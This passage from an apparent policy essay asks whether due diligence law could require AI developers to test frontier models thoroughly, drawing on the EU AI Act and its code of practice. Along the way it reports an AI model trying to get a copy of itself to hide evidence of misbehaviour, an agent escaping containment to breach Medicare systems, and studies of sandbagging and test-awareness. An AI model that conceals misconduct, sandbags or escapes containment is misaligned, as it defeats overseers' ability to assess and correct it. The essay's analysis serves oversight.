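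An official can check effort much more easily. The company's records can show which harnesses its staff tried, how many attempts they ran, how much computing time they used and why they stopped. An obligation of conduct is therefore the better fit. A higher score from somebody else could be good evidence of a breach, but would not prove one by itself. If a customer triples a model's score within a week by switching on two ordinary settings, the company should have to explain why its own testers never tried them.

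The law has to require this effort because companies may not always make it voluntarily. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find the settings that raised its puzzle score. A developer has less reason to look for settings that make its model better at helping someone build a weapon, since a high score may delay the release.

### From the state to the developer

A duty to evaluate AI models would need two steps, like the seabed opinion's "responsibility to ensure". International law would bind the state, and the state would bind and supervise the developer. When a developer hides a test in which its model gave useful help with a dangerous virus, the state is probably in breach if no law required companies to report such results, or if no official ever asked to see any.

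The European Union's AI Act shows how a state might bind and supervise developers, although the EU did not claim that international law required it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some about independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

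Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of enabling large cyberattacks or of humans losing control of a model.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that developers still partly define what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. That is slightly too strong for companies that follow the code, because they must keep track of their key decisions. But they have to justify their choice of methods only if the AI Office asks, and the public may never see the answer. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices,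 which would let outsiders see them without limiting what companies can choose.

### The legal elements as questions about a test

The elements the ICJ listed for climate change translate fairly directly into questions about an evaluation. The last column shows the nearest provision in the EU code.

| Legal element | Question about the test | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of risk | Did the effort increase with the harm the ability could cause? | Scrutiny in proportion to the risk |
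| Current methods | Did the testers use the best methods known at the time? | "At least" state-of-the-art elicitation |
| Published standards | Did the company follow them or give reasons for departing from them? | Justification for the methods it relies on |
| The developer's means | Did it use the staff, money and computing power it could reasonably spare? | Adequate resources, and usually at least 20 working days |
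| Plausible warning signs | Did it investigate odd results before it had proof of danger? | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Assessment and monitoring | Did it test before release, and again when the model or the methods changed? | Full assessment before release, and normally a new report every six months for the most capable models |
| Notification | Did it promptly tell those who could act? | First report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |

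The elements can conflict. If a company of thirty people trains a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, the severity of the risk calls for extensive testing, but the company's means call for less. The code allows small firms some simpler procedures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists staff, money, information and computing power as the resources that people managing risk should receive. A company that cannot afford adequate tests can postpone the release, so limited means should excuse it less than they excuse a poor country that needs electricity.

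GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed plausible warning signs. METR observed that the model reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Under the seabed chamber's approach to precaution, both observations would oblige a developer to investigate further, even though neither proves that the model could do serious harm.

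Notification is the weakest match. Under the code, a company reports incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. If the Medicare breach had counted as a serious incident under the code, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning about it, but someone would still have had to notify Australia.

### An evaluation plan at two dates

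The reasonableness test from the whaling judgment can show whether a particular evaluation was diligent. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could break into a hospital's network without human help. The company's stated aim is to detect a success rate of 5 per cent or more, since an attacker can run the model again after each failure. The figures in this example are invented.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
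|---|---|---|
| Attempts planned | 60 | 60 |
| Attempts run | 20 | 60 |
| Cost of each attempt | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Harness keeps the model's reasoning | No | No |
| Chance of seeing at least one success, on the knowledge of the time | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |

If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that sixty attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. The 2025 plan therefore suited its aim, because it gave the company about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the danger. But to meet a release date, the company stopped after twenty failed attempts, which left about a 36 per cent chance of missing it.

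A court could find this by comparing the attempts with the company's own aim. The other forty attempts would have cost $20,000, so the company would need a very good explanation for not making them.

In September 2026 the company tests a new model and runs all sixty attempts, but by then OpenAI has published its finding that discarding a model's reasoning cut its puzzle score to about a third. Assume that the old harness cuts the success rate here by the same proportion. A model that could succeed in 5 per cent of attempts then succeeds in only 1.7 per cent, and the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 95 to 64 per cent. That is no higher than the year before, when the company ran a third as many attempts.

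The old harness had also weakened the 2025 test, and the real chance of detection was only about 29 per cent. If nobody could reasonably have known this, the company was at fault only for stopping early. As with the chemical works of 1950, the harness became inadequate because of what people learned about it. Keeping it in 2026 would be hard to defend, especially if changing it takes an afternoon.

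These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a broken tool makes every attempt fail, sixty failures provide no more evidence than one, so a careful company would also read the records of what the model did. Under the code, evaluations should have enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score.

The company should also decide beforehand how to score cheating. Getting in through a flaw that exists only in the test is little evidence that the model could break into a real hospital's network, but an unexpected shortcut that also exists in real networks would be useful to an attacker. The safest course is to report the result both with and without the successes that involved cheating, as METR did.

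The law has to set the aim, because a company that promised only to measure its model in the standard harness would pass the whaling test in both years. The code partly does this by requiring elicitation that at least matches what the relevant criminals could manage. It does not describe those criminals, although its rules against model theft do describe an attacking group of about ten professionals with several months and up to a million euros. A similar description for misuse would make it much easier to check whether a company had tried hard enough.

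### Texts and bodies that could set the standard

The code's definitions resemble those of best available techniques, but they usefully separate "best practice" from the "state of the art". Best practice is whatever method developers accept as the best at a given time, while the state of the art is the forefront of research and technology and goes beyond best practice. Because the code requires at least the state of the art for elicitation, a company cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are equally weak.

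American courts have reached a similar conclusion about negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that the tug lost. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have potential legal weight in American courts, since judges may use them to decide what was reasonable.

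OSPAR's definition is still clearer than the code's in one respect, because it requires a technique to have been proven suitable in practice and takes its cost into account. Under the code, it is harder to say when a new way of testing models has reached the "forefront". Developers probably should not all have to adopt a method because of a single unreviewed paper, but they should have to adopt a cheap setting that several testers have confirmed.

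Developers' practice was well behind the code in 2025. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' public reports with the code's requirements on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". These five may have done work they did not publish, but outsiders could not tell. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

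A court would therefore find little evidence of a common practice among developers, but it would find a detailed written standard in the code. The code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The code could not by itself bind a state outside the EU, but it could be evidence of what a careful developer does, much as the ICJ used non-binding climate standards.

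No body yet has the authority on AI science that the IPCC has on climate science. The closest is probably the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also helped lead the drafting of the EU code. The UN's new scientific panel will synthesise and analyse existing research, according to Just Security. It has the advantage of a mandate from the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

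Either could settle general questions, such as whether models sometimes hide their abilities or how much a harness can change a score, but would probably not decide whether one company's test was adequate. The IPCC, similarly, does not judge individual power stations.

Their assessments also depend on evidence that companies control. Researchers anywhere can check a temperature record, but they often cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model.

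A body like the OSPAR Commission would be more useful for developing testing methods than another IPCC. The AI Office is moving in this direction. It has published the European Commission's workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and the EU has a scientific panel of 60 experts. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of drawing on the panel's recommendations and guiding companies on how to evaluate models and how long evaluations take.

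### Where the analogy is weak

The science of testing AI models is much less mature than toxicology or hydrology. METR drew three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test data, and they differ by a factor of more than twenty. Due diligence can still be applied when data are poor, as in the Trail Smelter case, where the arbitrators waited for better measurements before making a final ruling. But a judge needs some agreement among experts about what counts as a decent test. Without it, a court could find against a company that ran no test, but would struggle to choose between two serious tests.

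Another difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas rivers and whales do not react to the purpose of a study. Testers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms. The AI Security Institute had one team create sandbagging models and another try to detect them with ten methods. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score does not prove sandbagging. That matters less to a company that only wants to know the most its model can do.

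Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and the EU later added tests on public roads. The AI equivalent of those road tests is monitoring after release, together with access to the developer's internal systems.

METR considers such access essential. It took Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If later models appear to misbehave less, they may be safer or merely better at hiding it, and METR thinks the usual pre-release tests cannot show which.

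Trade secrets make that access difficult. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In its 2025 evaluation of another OpenAI model, METR relied partly on the company's own assertions about elicitation.

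METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. Companies were involved in all but three, which covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and computing credits.

A regulator can read secrets without publishing them, and under the code the AI Office generally receives developers' reports without redactions. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies. A foreign government would see much less. The 2001 articles on transboundary harm similarly let the state of origin withhold industrial secrets from its neighbour.

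Testing methods can change within months, which is an argument for a duty tied to current knowledge. The code requires a company to update its report on a model within a "reasonable amount of time" when better evaluation methods appear or when something else suggests that its assessment was materially inaccurate. Without that time, companies would have to restart every evaluation whenever somebody published a new technique.

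Only a few countries host the leading developers. The code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the safety chapter, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Supervising so few companies is easier than supervising thousands of fishing vessels. But having so few host countries makes a customary rule harder to establish, because courts look especially at what the most affected states do. Without American and Chinese practice, the case for a customary duty to evaluate models would be weak.

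As with climate claims against the United States or China, an injured country would probably have no international court to go to. It could still protest or, if a breach were clear, take countermeasures. In the near future, the standard is more likely to matter in national law, when the AI Office reviews a company's evaluation or an American court decides whether a developer was negligent. International judges could look to those decisions as examples if a case ever reached them.

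### Fixed minimums and duties of result

Some parts of an evaluation depend very little on new knowledge, and for these a fixed minimum would be better than a flexible standard. A law could require every developer of an advanced model to test it before release, include a version with the fewest safeguards in those tests, keep full records and let a qualified outsider repeat the main tests. The code already contains most of this and describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. An official with no training in AI can check whether a company met such rules, and companies can know in advance what the rules require.

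A legal minimum is dangerous if companies treat it as all they have to do. It would also go out of date quickly if it named a particular harness or test. The law should therefore specify the steps and let due diligence determine the methods. In the invented example, a fixed rule could have required the company to complete the attempts it had planned, but only a standard tied to current knowledge would have required it to replace the harness in 2026.

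A duty of result makes sense where people can observe the result, such as whether a state has a law on testing and an authority to enforce it, or whether a company submitted its report before release.

Containment during a test is another area where it would be fair to make the developer pay for any damage, however careful it had been. Investigators can establish whether an agent reached an outside computer without permission, and the developer controls the network on which the test runs. The hospital or ministry whose computer is breached can do much less to prevent it and may not notice, as Australia did not.

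Strict liability could also discourage companies from looking for past escapes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of old agent runs, and a company that must pay for every escape it finds has a reason to skip such a review. The law could reduce this problem by penalizing concealed escapes much more heavily than promptly reported ones. The code takes a small step in this direction by not treating the report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing.
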